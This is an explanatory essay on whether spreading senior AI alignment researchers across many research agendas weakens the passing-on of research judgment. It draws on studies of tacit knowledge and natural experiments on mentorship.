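# Thin mentorship in AI alignment: does spreading senior researchers over many agendas stop judgment from being passed on?

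## What is the worry about thin mentorship?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The UK government adds, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), that the systems must keep doing so as they become more capable, without harmful side effects. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers who want funding to work on either preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or building systems that don't attempt them.

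Researchers disagree about how to do either, and they have split into agendas, which are research programmes that each have their own problem, methods and view of how the work reduces risk from AI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) describes dozens of them. Four examples show how much they differ.

- Interpretability researchers take a trained model apart. They break it into components, describe what each component computes, and then intervene on the components to check the description.
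- Scalable oversight deals with AI outputs that people cannot practically check for themselves, which is roughly how *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) defines it. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.
- Agent foundations is mostly mathematics and philosophy. Its researchers look for exact definitions of things like agency and optimization, which a plan for aligning a very capable system might need.
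- Control researchers assume that the model is already misaligned and working against its safeguards. They design procedures that get useful work out of it anyway.

A good week's work in agent foundations might produce a lemma, while in interpretability it might produce a failed attempt to change a model's behaviour through one of its components. Someone who can tell a promising lemma from a useless one may not be able to tell which failed experiment is worth trying again.

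### Why the field runs many agendas at once

Nobody knows which agenda will work. In a 2025 paper listed by Arb Research, a Google DeepMind team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable features, and gave the method lower priority. Scalable oversight has made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that no leading AI company has been documented using its protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that its contributors agree critical research on managing AI risk still lies ahead.

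Under that much uncertainty, pursuing several agendas in parallel is a hedge. If each agenda has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, they fail together when it is false, and the figure falls towards 10%. Kidd (2023) therefore asks for agendas with "decorrelated failure modes" in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a memo on how to build the field.

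Funders and training programmes reason similarly. MATS, an independent fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, tries to pick mentors who form a "diverse portfolio of research bets", according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that its fund gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, which contributes to the fund, told the UK government that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions.

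Putting all researchers on the best agenda, instead of spreading them over many, works badly if that agenda's steps have to happen in order. *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can do side by side. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time, even if all the divisible work gets done. The numbers are invented, and the author expects the real landscape to be messier.

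One reader objected that the post's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as the speed of wartime technology suggests. Someone replied that alignment has not reached the engineering stage, and that a large workforce can help only after someone works out what a solution would involve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that, in technology generally, extra research effort helps only while people can still divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

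Pursuing more agendas improves the chance that one of them turns out to be short, but it doesn't remove a minimum time that applies to all of them. If every agenda takes at least 25 years, pursuing ten will still take at least 25.

Sequential work also has to outlast the people who start it. *A note about differential technological development* suggests that theoretical fields may advance only when a new generation grows up with a half-finished framework, knows it well enough to see what is wrong with it, and replaces it. If that's right, training successors is part of the research, and an agenda that trains none may end unfinished.

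### The argument in five premises

A mentor, in what follows, is an experienced researcher who guides a newcomer's project over weeks or years. A fellow is a participant in a mentored programme such as MATS. A lineage is the chain of mentors and students through which an agenda's working judgment is handed on. With those terms, the worry runs like this:

1. Good research needs judgment that nobody has written down.
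2. This judgment passes mainly through close work with someone who has it.
3. Few people have it, and their time is short.
4. Part of it is specific to an agenda.
5. Senior people work on many different agendas.

Therefore many lineages train too few successors, or train them badly.

No study has tested the whole argument on alignment research, and some of the premises are much easier to check than others.

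The claim about unwritten judgment rests mostly on argument and on the testimony of people who train researchers. Rocket and colleagues call this judgment "taste", and include in it choosing questions and hypotheses, measuring progress, and deciding when to drop a line of research. Kidd writes that mentors have a lot of knowledge that is hard to get any other way. He adds that this might matter more in alignment because the field has little "ground truth" compared with other technical sciences, except possibly in interpretability. A researcher with a bad theory of how to align a future system may get no correction from experiments, and so has to learn from someone who can see the mistake.

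Kidd argues that passing on judgment requires close contact, because a mentor gives fast feedback and steers newcomers away from predictable mistakes. *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the traditional picture of scientific training in a similar way, with a trainee learning a field's norms, methods and standards from an established expert. But Kidd thinks courses can train research contributors and engineers at scale, because the courses depend on machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful, and not on alignment researchers. The bottleneck he describes is in research leads, the people who set a direction. To help measure the effect of mentorship, a fellowship could track the applicants who just made its cut-off and those who just missed it, though the comparison would mix the mentor's effect with that of the stipend, the office and the other fellows.

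The shortage of mentors is easier to measure, since mentors and their hours can be counted, but the evidence so far is mainly qualitative. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and reported that technical organizations lack senior people to supervise juniors, even where money is available. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Organizations respond by hiring people who need little supervision, which leaves fewer places where a junior can learn. These are impressions from interviews at organizations that MATS selected, and MATS has an interest in the subject because it runs a mentoring programme. The interviews also found that some larger organizations could supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

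Much less is known about how far judgment is specific to an agenda. The argument that it is specific is that a research lead has to "own", in Kidd's word, a particular account of how AI could cause harm and how the research would prevent it. Some evidence suggests that mentors pass on the habits of their own part of the field. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which collects expert views on research with human participants in AI safety and ethics, junior researchers who want to do such studies are often discouraged by supervisors, and some hide their interest. This finding is about methods across a whole field, so it doesn't show that judgment differs between agendas, but it does suggest that mentors can pass on blind spots along with skill.

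However, much of a researcher's judgment may carry over from one agenda to another. For example, knowing when an experiment is too vague to be informative is useful on nearly any agenda. Kidd reports that MATS fellows have produced useful criticisms of their mentors' agendas, which at least shows that they did not simply adopt their mentors' views. If most taste is general, a researcher from a neighbouring agenda could, after some reading, take over one that had lost its senior researcher, and the spread of senior people would matter far less. The main crux may be how much judgment is agenda-specific, which is also the hardest part to measure.

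Arb Research's staffing estimates give a rough measure of the spread. They are in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work shared by part-time staff. The estimates range from 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents, to over 500 for the routine work of adjusting models through further training. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used public information, and the estimates include people who could not yet train anyone else. The spread may also increase, because most of the technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed expect that within two years they will place more value on people who create new research paradigms. A talented fellow who founds a new agenda benefits the overall portfolio but does not carry on the old agenda.

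Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion also requires some idea of how many successors a lineage needs and whether a given agenda ought to have them. When a field spreads its researchers over many risky agendas, it expects some to fail, and researchers should leave an agenda whose central idea has failed. The worry applies to agendas that run out of people before anyone has found out whether the idea was any good.

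### Three things that "thin" can mean

"Thin mentorship" can refer to at least three outcomes. A line of mentors and students can end, continue with weaker judgment, or continue with sound judgment but grow slowly. A hypothetical agenda with one mentor and two fellows a year illustrates the differences.

After five years, ten fellows have passed through. If each has a one in ten chance of staying and becoming a mentor in the same agenda, they produce one successor on average, but the chance that none of them becomes a mentor is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a one in twenty chance each, that rises to about 60%. If no fellow becomes a mentor and the original mentor takes a job elsewhere, the lineage ends. Someone may pick up the papers later, but that person has to rebuild whatever the papers left out.

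Suppose the mentor leaves after two years, and one of the first four fellows takes over after completing only one three-month project. The agenda still has one mentor and two fellows a year, so the headcount doesn't change. The new mentor knows which experiments their predecessor ran but may not know why the predecessor abandoned others, and the next fellows will learn from this new mentor. Nobody may have been able to foresee the problem. Organizations told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

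In the slow case, the mentor stays and trains people well. One former fellow becomes a second mentor in year six, so the agenda can take four fellows a year. If the number of mentors doubles every six years, the agenda will have four mentors and eight fellows a year in year twelve. That growth is healthy if the work has decades to run, but someone who expects very powerful AI within ten years would expect the agenda to have no more than two mentors by then.

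Employment and publication records can show that a lineage has ended, and a count of mentors over time can show slow growth. Weaker judgment is harder to detect because fellows and papers keep appearing, so someone competent has to assess the work itself. The remedies can also conflict. A mentor who spends twice as long with each fellow may protect the quality of the lineage, but can train only half as many people in the same hours.

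## What does a mentor pass on that a paper cannot?

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that science depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gives the example that a cyclist can ride well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance.

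Polanyi explains this through attention. A skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without focusing on them. A batter watches the ball, and misses if they look at the bat instead. Experts can focus on the parts and describe some of them, but a learner who masters each part separately still has to find the knack of combining them.

He thinks some kinds of judgment work the same way. Medical students can read lists of symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to recognize a disease in a patient by practising under a teacher. The teacher can point at a case, but the student has to work out which features matter. A student who manages this has discovered something the teacher could not say.

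*Tacit Knowledge*, a guide from the London School of Economics, quotes Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) on apprenticeship. Polanyi says that an apprentice who imitates a master picks up rules that the master doesn't explicitly know, and that an art nobody practises for a generation is "altogether lost". He adds that the apprentice has to imitate uncritically, so presumably they pick up the master's bad habits too.

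Polanyi calls these rules "unspecifiable", which according to the guide could mean two things. On a weak reading, people can follow the rules without spelling them out. On a strong reading, nobody could ever spell them out. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if someone knows how to do something, there must be an answer to how it is done, and he suspected that people talked of tacit knowledge to avoid looking for that answer. The worry about thin mentorship depends only on the weak reading. If an agenda's last senior researcher leaves before anyone has written their judgment down, it makes little difference that someone could have. But on the weak reading, unlike the strong one, getting senior people to write more could be a remedy.

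### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied physicists' attempts to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later people at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

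The laser makes a good test because success is easy to recognize. People with experience could put together another of the simpler model in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable by then. The laboratories that successfully copied it had learned through visits, phone calls or people who moved between laboratories. Everyone who taught the technique successfully had a working laser of their own. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

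Some of the gap was deliberate, because the laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian group told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let others repeat it. But people who wanted to help also left things out, because they didn't know what mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that followed this advice found the electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British group had successfully used electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

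Collins warns that his case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the work was experimental. Other surveys had suggested that theorists don't think they learn much outside formal channels such as papers. He answers that people can be unaware of where they learned something. That is reasonable, but it makes his argument hard to test on theoretical work, so it is unclear how far his findings apply to agent foundations.

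### Measuring sapphire

Collins's second case involved people who already had a lot of relevant skill. A group at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years that sapphire has an extremely high quality factor, or Q, a measure of how slowly vibrations die away. Their best figure was 400 million. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. None of them got above about 50 million until 1999 (Collins, 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*).

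The method sounds simple. The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and records how fast the vibration fades. Friction at the thread or clamp drains energy and makes the vibration fade faster, so mistakes nearly always make the measured Q too low.

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The group spent three more weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal that Checkhov had left them, before he checked his notebooks and found that it was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week that included 90 hours in the laboratory, the group measured a Q of over 100 million. One member of the group later repeated the result at Stanford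 with no Russian present.

Collins describes what they had learned by watching:

- Checkhov would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a low reading. The Glasgow group had been accepting a figure after a morning of similar results.
- He used a poorer vacuum for exploratory runs, which halved the two and a half hours that the group spent pumping before each one.
- He hung the crystal on a very short, fine silk thread. The group had used longer suspensions made of piano wire.
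- He greased the thread, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Moscow group had already mentioned in a book that a film of fat was important, but nobody had words for the right amount.

Collins sorts what personal contact can transmit into five kinds. Experts may leave a trick out of a paper, either to conceal it or for lack of space. They may not realize what a newcomer needs to hear, while the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. They may be able to point to something they can't describe, such as the right amount of grease. They may do something important without noticing, and a visitor copies it without noticing either. The fifth kind is abilities that people acquire only by immersion, such as speaking their native language. Collins thinks this last kind played no major part in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. So someone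 might eventually write down most of what passed between them, once they knew it mattered.

Contact also gave the Glasgow group a reason to keep going. After a few days in Moscow they trusted the Russian results, even though they hadn't seen a high-Q measurement, and they kept trusting them through months of failure. But it was possible to succeed without contact. Collins notes that an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

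The physicists in both cases had the kind of "ground truth" that Kidd finds scarce in alignment. A laser that doesn't work is plainly a failed copy, and the Glasgow group could tell from a low Q that something was still missing.

### What research taste consists of

Alignment researchers often call this kind of judgment "research taste", and they draw its boundaries differently. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, uses it for roughly the ability to choose good problems in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The MATS definition is wider, and a broader use still covers every decision in a project that has no obvious right answer. On that use, taste has at least four parts:

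- Choosing problems means judging whether a question is important and whether anyone could answer it with the tools they have.
- Exploring means deciding which odd results to follow up, and when to leave a thread alone.
- Designing experiments means finding a test that would come out differently under two competing explanations.
- Judging results means working out how much a finding supports, and what else could have produced it.

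Feedback on these arrives at very different speeds. A researcher often finds a bug in their code within minutes, and may find out that an experiment was badly designed within hours or days. But testing whether a research idea was good can take months, so, as Olah points out, researchers get feedback on their choices only a few times a year. A fellow who does one three-month project after another might fix hundreds of bugs in a year but learn the outcome of only four choices of problem. Even those four outcomes are hard to interpret, because a good idea can fail through poor execution.

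A mentor can speed up a fellow's learning by reacting to ideas that nobody has tried yet. If a mentor comments on 20 ideas in one meeting, the fellow gets feedback on as many ideas as they could test in five years of three-month projects. But the comments are only guesses about what would happen, so if the mentor is consistently wrong in some way, the fellow will learn the same error.

### One supervision meeting

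Suppose a fellow working on interpretability trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. The probe is right on 96% of 1,000 statements, and the fellow thinks they have found where the model represents truth.

The fellow brings this result to the meeting and mentions in passing that the probe works almost as well on the model's first layer. The mentor is more interested in that than in the 96%. The first layer has done little of the processing needed to represent whether a statement is true, so the probe may be detecting something more superficial. The fellow could have found the general fact about early layers in a paper, but in the meeting they learn that the first-layer figure, which they took for a detail, was the most informative part of their results.

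Before they look any further, the mentor asks how well the probe would do on statements about an unfamiliar subject. The fellow guesses 90% and the mentor guesses 60%. The mentor's guess comes from having watched many probes fail, and the fellow learns how far their own sense of what is normal differs from the mentor's. They could easily write both numbers down, and a table of how past probes performed would also help the fellow guess better next time.

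The mentor then asks how the fellow made the false statements. The fellow added the word "not" to true ones, so a probe that detected only that word would do extremely well. The fellow has probably read the advice "check whether something simpler separates your two groups" several times, since it fits in a sentence. But there might be dozens of simpler things to check, and the mentor asked about the most likely one first. The fellow learns what to check first when a dataset was made this way.

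The fellow had planned to repeat the work on a larger model next, which would take two weeks. The mentor objects that the probe would probably score well there whichever explanation is right. They decide instead to test the probe on 200 new statements, half true and half false, with "not" in half of each group. Its accuracy should stay near 96% if it detects truth, but will fall to 50% if it detects only the word. This test takes an afternoon. The fellow can write down the design and the reason for it, and will probably be able to reuse both.

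Suppose the probe then gets 54%. The mentor says to drop the claim about truth but spend two more days on statements with better-matched wording. The mentor may have reasons for choosing two days rather than two weeks, or may only have a feeling about how often such repairs succeed. This judgment resembles what the Glasgow group called patience, and it is probably the hardest part of the meeting to write down.

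A transcript would preserve nearly everything the two people said. A reader would learn about the word "not", but they wouldn't have predicted their own result and then found out that the prediction was off. So some of a mentor's value may come from quick feedback on the fellow's own work rather than from knowledge that nobody can express. Any competent person with enough time could give that feedback if they knew the area well enough to spot the problem.

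### How much of taste is specific to an agenda?

Agendas matter because of that last condition. The table divides each part of taste into habits that probably carry over between agendas and knowledge that probably doesn't. This division is conjecture, based on examples rather than measurements.

| Part of taste | Probably general | Probably local to an agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Asking what anyone would do differently if they had the answer | Knowing which definitions of agency have already failed, and why |
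| Exploring | Checking the cheapest explanation of an anomaly first | Knowing which odd patterns in a model's activity usually come from the measuring tool |
| Designing experiments | Looking for a test on which two explanations disagree | Knowing which probes tend to pick up wording instead of meaning |
| Judging results | Being suspicious of a result that came out exactly as hoped | Knowing which steps in a proof tend to hide an unrealistic assumption |

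Scepticism and prioritising are mostly in the middle column. A good experimentalist from the control agenda would probably have been suspicious of the 96% too, but might have needed a week to find the problem that the interpretability mentor found in ten minutes. If so, local knowledge mainly saves time. It may matter more in agent foundations, where no quick experiment will expose a bad definition and an outsider with excellent general judgment could spend a year working on one.

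Newcomers to alignment may hear that research taste from other fields often transfers badly and can bring unhelpful habits. They may also hear that good judgment is largely one general skill, so that getting better at one part of research improves the others. These claims can both be true, because judgment can be general across the tasks of one agenda without being general across agendas. A researcher who comes to understand neural networks better will choose better problems and design better experiments, but that knowledge might be of little use in another agenda.

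The sapphire case gives some evidence on how well judgment carries over to neighbouring work, at least in physics. The Glasgow physicists were experienced experimenters, but they still fell far short of the Russian figure because of details specific to this measurement, like thread and grease. Even patience was partly specific to the task, since they presumably knew that careful measurement takes time, but not that this one took days of tiny adjustments. But their general skill let them learn the specifics in a few weeks of joint work, spread over a year. Polanyi gives a much slower example, the taxonomist, who needs many years of practice to become expert at classifying new insects.

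If the local part of an alignment agenda is more like sapphire, a researcher from a neighbouring agenda could take it over after a few weeks with someone who knows it, as long as this happened before that person left. If it is more like taxonomy, a few weeks would be far too short.

The number of people who hold the knowledge may also matter. In a later book, which Taber (2013) reviews, Collins argues that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a community and not to any individual. If so, a fellow who joins a group of ten can absorb standards from all of them, and the group can lose a member without losing the standards. An agenda with only one mentor could lose its standards when that mentor leaves. But neighbouring agendas may share a community, with the same seminars and reviewers, in which case some of the knowledge would survive the loss of any one agenda's mentor.

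### Can researchers write taste down?

Olah's exercises are an attempt to teach taste explicitly. In the first one, a researcher lists their ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they still disagree about after thinking it over. The others need less of a mentor's time. Researchers can compare their expectations with what happens when other people try ideas they also had. They can interview colleagues about how they choose problems. They can read the history of science and ask why some people saw an important direction that their contemporaries ignored, or try to state the best case for a neighbouring school with different taste.

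A mentor's rating is quick and depends on the mentor's judgment. Watching other people's projects is a slower exercise, but the feedback comes from how the projects turned out. It could be useful on an agenda with few mentors, if enough people doing related work are trying similar ideas. It might also help a fellow notice a blind spot they picked up from a mentor.

Olah's evidence for the exercises is his own impression. He thinks his taste has improved, that doing some things like this helped, and that the exercises have occasionally helped people he mentored or managed. He calls the post a rough note and says he is hardly an expert. People who do exercises like these are likely also doing research and talking to good colleagues, so it would be hard to tell from experience alone which of these made the difference. A fairer test would give the exercises to a random half of a group of fellows,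 then ask everyone in the group to predict which of a set of finished but unpublished projects had worked.

Some of the researchers whose replies Olah collected doubt that mentors' opinions are good feedback. Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everyone had called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we hear less from people who ignored good advice and failed. He also suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

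Collins suggests that experimenters report in their papers how hard a result was to get. In his made-up example, a first success takes 17 months and about 165 runs, and later ones take around seven runs each. An interpretability researcher could similarly report how many probes they trained before one worked, and how long they kept trying after the first failures. That would give a newcomer some idea of when to persist and when to stop, though they would still have to judge whether their own failures were of the same kind.

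## Do good mentors make good researchers, or only choose them?

Good mentors probably both train good researchers and choose them, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Students of leading scientists often become leading scientists. This pattern would appear even if mentors taught nothing, because strong students look for strong mentors and famous mentors can choose from more applicants.

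Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants are very talented and each have a 50% chance of a successful career, while the other 80 each have a 10% chance. A famous mentor takes ten of the talented applicants, and an unknown mentor takes ten of the others. On average, five of the famous mentor's students will succeed, compared with one of the unknown mentor's. Neither mentor has had any effect, but the famous one seems to make students five times as likely to succeed.

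The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates and found that most had been quite selective about their mentors, according to Chariker, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won the prize.

Mentors also provide money, equipment, introductions and a well-known name. If a good mentor's effect comes mostly from these, grants and introductions could make up for a shortage of mentors. If it comes mostly from choosing stronger researchers, an agenda mainly needs better applicants. A shortage of mentors stops judgment from being passed on only to the extent that researchers learn it from their mentors' training.

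### Comparing students who look alike on paper

One way to address the selection problem is to record as much as possible about students and mentors, then compare pairs that look similar. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 239,931 mentor-student pairs in the biosciences. It counted each student's papers in 6,847 journals that rank in the top 5% on three citation measures.

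During training, students published more in these journals if they wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor, or if the mentor had more students at the time. After training, both relationships turned slightly negative. Students whose share of joint papers was ten percentage points higher were about 0.1 percentage points less likely to publish in one of these journals in the next five years. Among those who did publish in them, students with a ten-point higher share had about 4% fewer papers a year.

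Perhaps a mentor's name and resources help students publish, and this help fades when they leave. But the study can't separate training from resources, because a joint paper may combine the mentor's feedback, funding and reputation. It can't rule out selection either. Students' rate of publishing in these journals during training correlated at 0.82 with their rate over the next five years, while the mentor's citation record correlated at only 0.17. Zeng and colleagues note that the persistence could come from selection, from early success attracting more success, or from something students learned. They also warn against using their results to argue for less collaboration with mentors.

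Joint papers are a poor measure of mentorship. AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2019), in *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations*, counted any senior co-author in the same discipline and at the same American institution as a mentor. That could include someone who ran one test and never advised the student. They retracted the journal version in 2020 after critics objected to this measure.

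### Mentors who had not yet won their prizes

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, looked for mentors who seemed equally good at the time, though one had a skill that only became obvious later. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched each mentor who went on to win a scientific prize with others who had a similar record up to the year of the prize, using 11 attributes that included field, publications, citations, number of students and university rank.

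Mentors with the same visible record should attract similar students. So if the future prizewinner's students do better, they probably learned something from a skill that the mentor's record didn't show. Ma and colleagues counted only the students who graduated before their mentor won, to exclude any better students the prize itself attracted.

| Student's later success | Raw ratio, future prizewinners' students to others | Odds ratio after adjustment | Approximate 95% interval |
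|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Did both and was in the top 25% for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The intervals come from the standard errors that Ma and colleagues report. The adjusted figures account for other differences between the students, such as citations and number of co-authors. Some of the drop from the raw ratios may come from removing the effect of good mentors choosing better students. But good mentoring probably also increases a student's citations, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect of mentoring too. The rows also overlap, because about three quarters of the association with Academy membership came through students who had won prizes.

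Some evidence suggests that the matching worked. The two groups of students found first jobs at similarly ranked universities. The future prizewinners' students started more slowly, averaging 28 citations a year to the others' 37, and overtook them about ten years after graduation. If the future prizewinners had only picked the most able students, we might expect those students to have led from the start.

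However, the future prizewinners may have picked students willing to spend years on difficult problems, which would also produce a slow start and a strong finish. Students hear things about mentors that don't appear in publication records, such as who has an exciting unfinished project. A mentor who is good at spotting important problems may also be good at spotting promising people.

Prizes are also an awkward measure of success. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes research suggesting that major honours tend to stay within narrow networks of mentors and students. That could reflect excellent training, but prizewinning mentors may also find it easier to recommend their former students for prizes. Ma and colleagues found similar raw ratios for students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. The prize is unlikely to have helped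 those students early in their careers, but the mentor could still have helped them later.

### The most successful students often changed topic

Ma and colleagues also found that students were more successful when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with that mentor. Mentors may disagree. In an older survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 62 productive mentors named their most successful students, and they overwhelmingly chose people whose careers closely resembled their own.

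This result is some evidence that mentors pass on tacit knowledge. If students did well mainly because they inherited a popular topic, those who stayed close to their mentor's topic should have done best. Students who moved away must have taken something that was useful on new problems. Ma and colleagues suggest it was tacit skill in things like choosing problems, framing questions and presenting results, though they didn't measure this directly.

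But the same result weakens the case for keeping students in one lineage, since judgment that carries over to new topics may also carry over between agendas. Leaving the agenda may also be best for a student but bad for the lineage.

But the most able and confident students may be the ones who choose their own topics, so the finding shouldn't be read as advice to leave a mentor's topic. Prizes also reward originality. A topic is also usually narrower than an agenda. An interpretability researcher who moves from probes to sparse autoencoders has changed topic but can still use most of what they know about neural networks. We can't tell from the study how well the same researcher would do in agent foundations.

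Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, examined whether students became mentors themselves, an outcome closer to what keeps a lineage going. They studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another for their postdoc. About 60% never trained anyone. Liénard and colleagues measured how similar two people's research was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, leaving out papers the two had written together.

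Scientists were more likely to become mentors if their two mentors worked on dissimilar things and their early work resembled both. Their odds of becoming a mentor were also 8.9% higher for each additional person their postdoctoral mentor trained per decade.

Liénard and colleagues tested two ways selection might explain this. Successful scientists might have moved from a less prolific mentor to a more prolific one, or into a thriving subfield. Neither pattern helped predict who became a mentor. But the study can't rule out that scientists who are unusually good at combining ideas both seek out dissimilar mentors and have better careers.

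Combining mentors may also be risky. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Having several supervisors helped on average, but having supervisors with very different expertise made scientists more likely to train many students and more likely to train none. An alignment fellow with mentors from control and agent foundations might find a valuable connection between the two, or might never become good enough at either.

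Resembling a mentor helped in Liénard's data and hurt in Ma's. One explanation is that Liénard's measure stops at the end of postdoctoral training, while Ma's covers whole careers. Students might do well to stay close to their mentors at first and branch out later. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found that students who kept more of their training topics in the first three years after training published more in leading journals later on, but over ten or twenty years, those who had kept more topics published less. The long-run comparison measures topics and publications over the same years, so it doesn't show that branching out caused the success.

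### Professors dismissed in 1933

The best way to remove selection is for something outside the control of students and mentors to decide who gets which mentor. In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, the law had removed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors (18%), who had produced 47% of the research when papers are weighted by citations.

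Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to study 690 people who received a mathematics PhD in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, while departments such as Hamburg and Munich lost none. Waldinger measured each department's quality by its professors' average record from 1925 to 1932, so the measure changed only when professors arrived or left. He then compared how students' outcomes changed across departments with different losses.

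This design removes much of the selection problem. It compares students at Göttingen with earlier students there, after allowing for changes that affected all German departments, so it accounts for the possibility that Göttingen always attracted the best students. The government also did not dismiss professors based on how promising their students were. The same policies drove out Jewish students, but leaving them out of the analysis did not change Waldinger's results.

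The effects were large. When the quality of a department rose by one standard deviation, its students became 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal (the average was 24%) and 10 points more likely to eventually become a full professor (the average was 19%). They also received 6.3 more lifetime citations (the average was 11). If selection explained the whole link between good departments and good students, these effects should have been close to zero.

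But Waldinger measured the quality of a department, so his results don't show what one mentor contributes. Students at Göttingen lost lecturers and potential advisers, and some also lost their own supervisor. Times Higher Education reported that the dismissals harmed students with highly cited supervisors most, which suggests that individual supervisors mattered. Even so, a student who lost a famous supervisor lost introductions and recommendations as well as advice, and had to finish a thesis during the disruption.

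In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of established professors' co-authors affected their output, but the quality of their local department did not. So newcomers seem to depend on the people around them in a way that experienced researchers don't. Waldinger attributes this to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university. A separate explanation, which could also be true, is that they need to absorb tacit knowledge.

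### When a leading scientist dies

Unexpected deaths provide another natural experiment. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They followed these scientists' co-authors at American medical schools (5,267 scientist and co-author pairs) and compared them with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators had not died.

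After a scientist's death, their co-authors' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on closely related topics. If the co-authors had lost access to money, we might expect a larger fall when the scientist had good connections at the main funding agency, but the fall was no larger in those cases. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

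The study is about relations between established researchers and is explicitly not a measure of mentorship. Some co-authors had trained under the researcher who died, and their output fell no more than that of other colleagues. That might mean they had already learned what their mentor could teach them, or that the mentor had taught them very little. To distinguish these, a study would need to compare students who lost a mentor halfway through training with students who lost one after finishing.

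The result suggests that losing a senior researcher hurts an agenda even if no students are involved, because the remaining researchers become somewhat less productive. But it doesn't cover who might replace the senior researcher. A later study of whole subfields found a more hopeful pattern.

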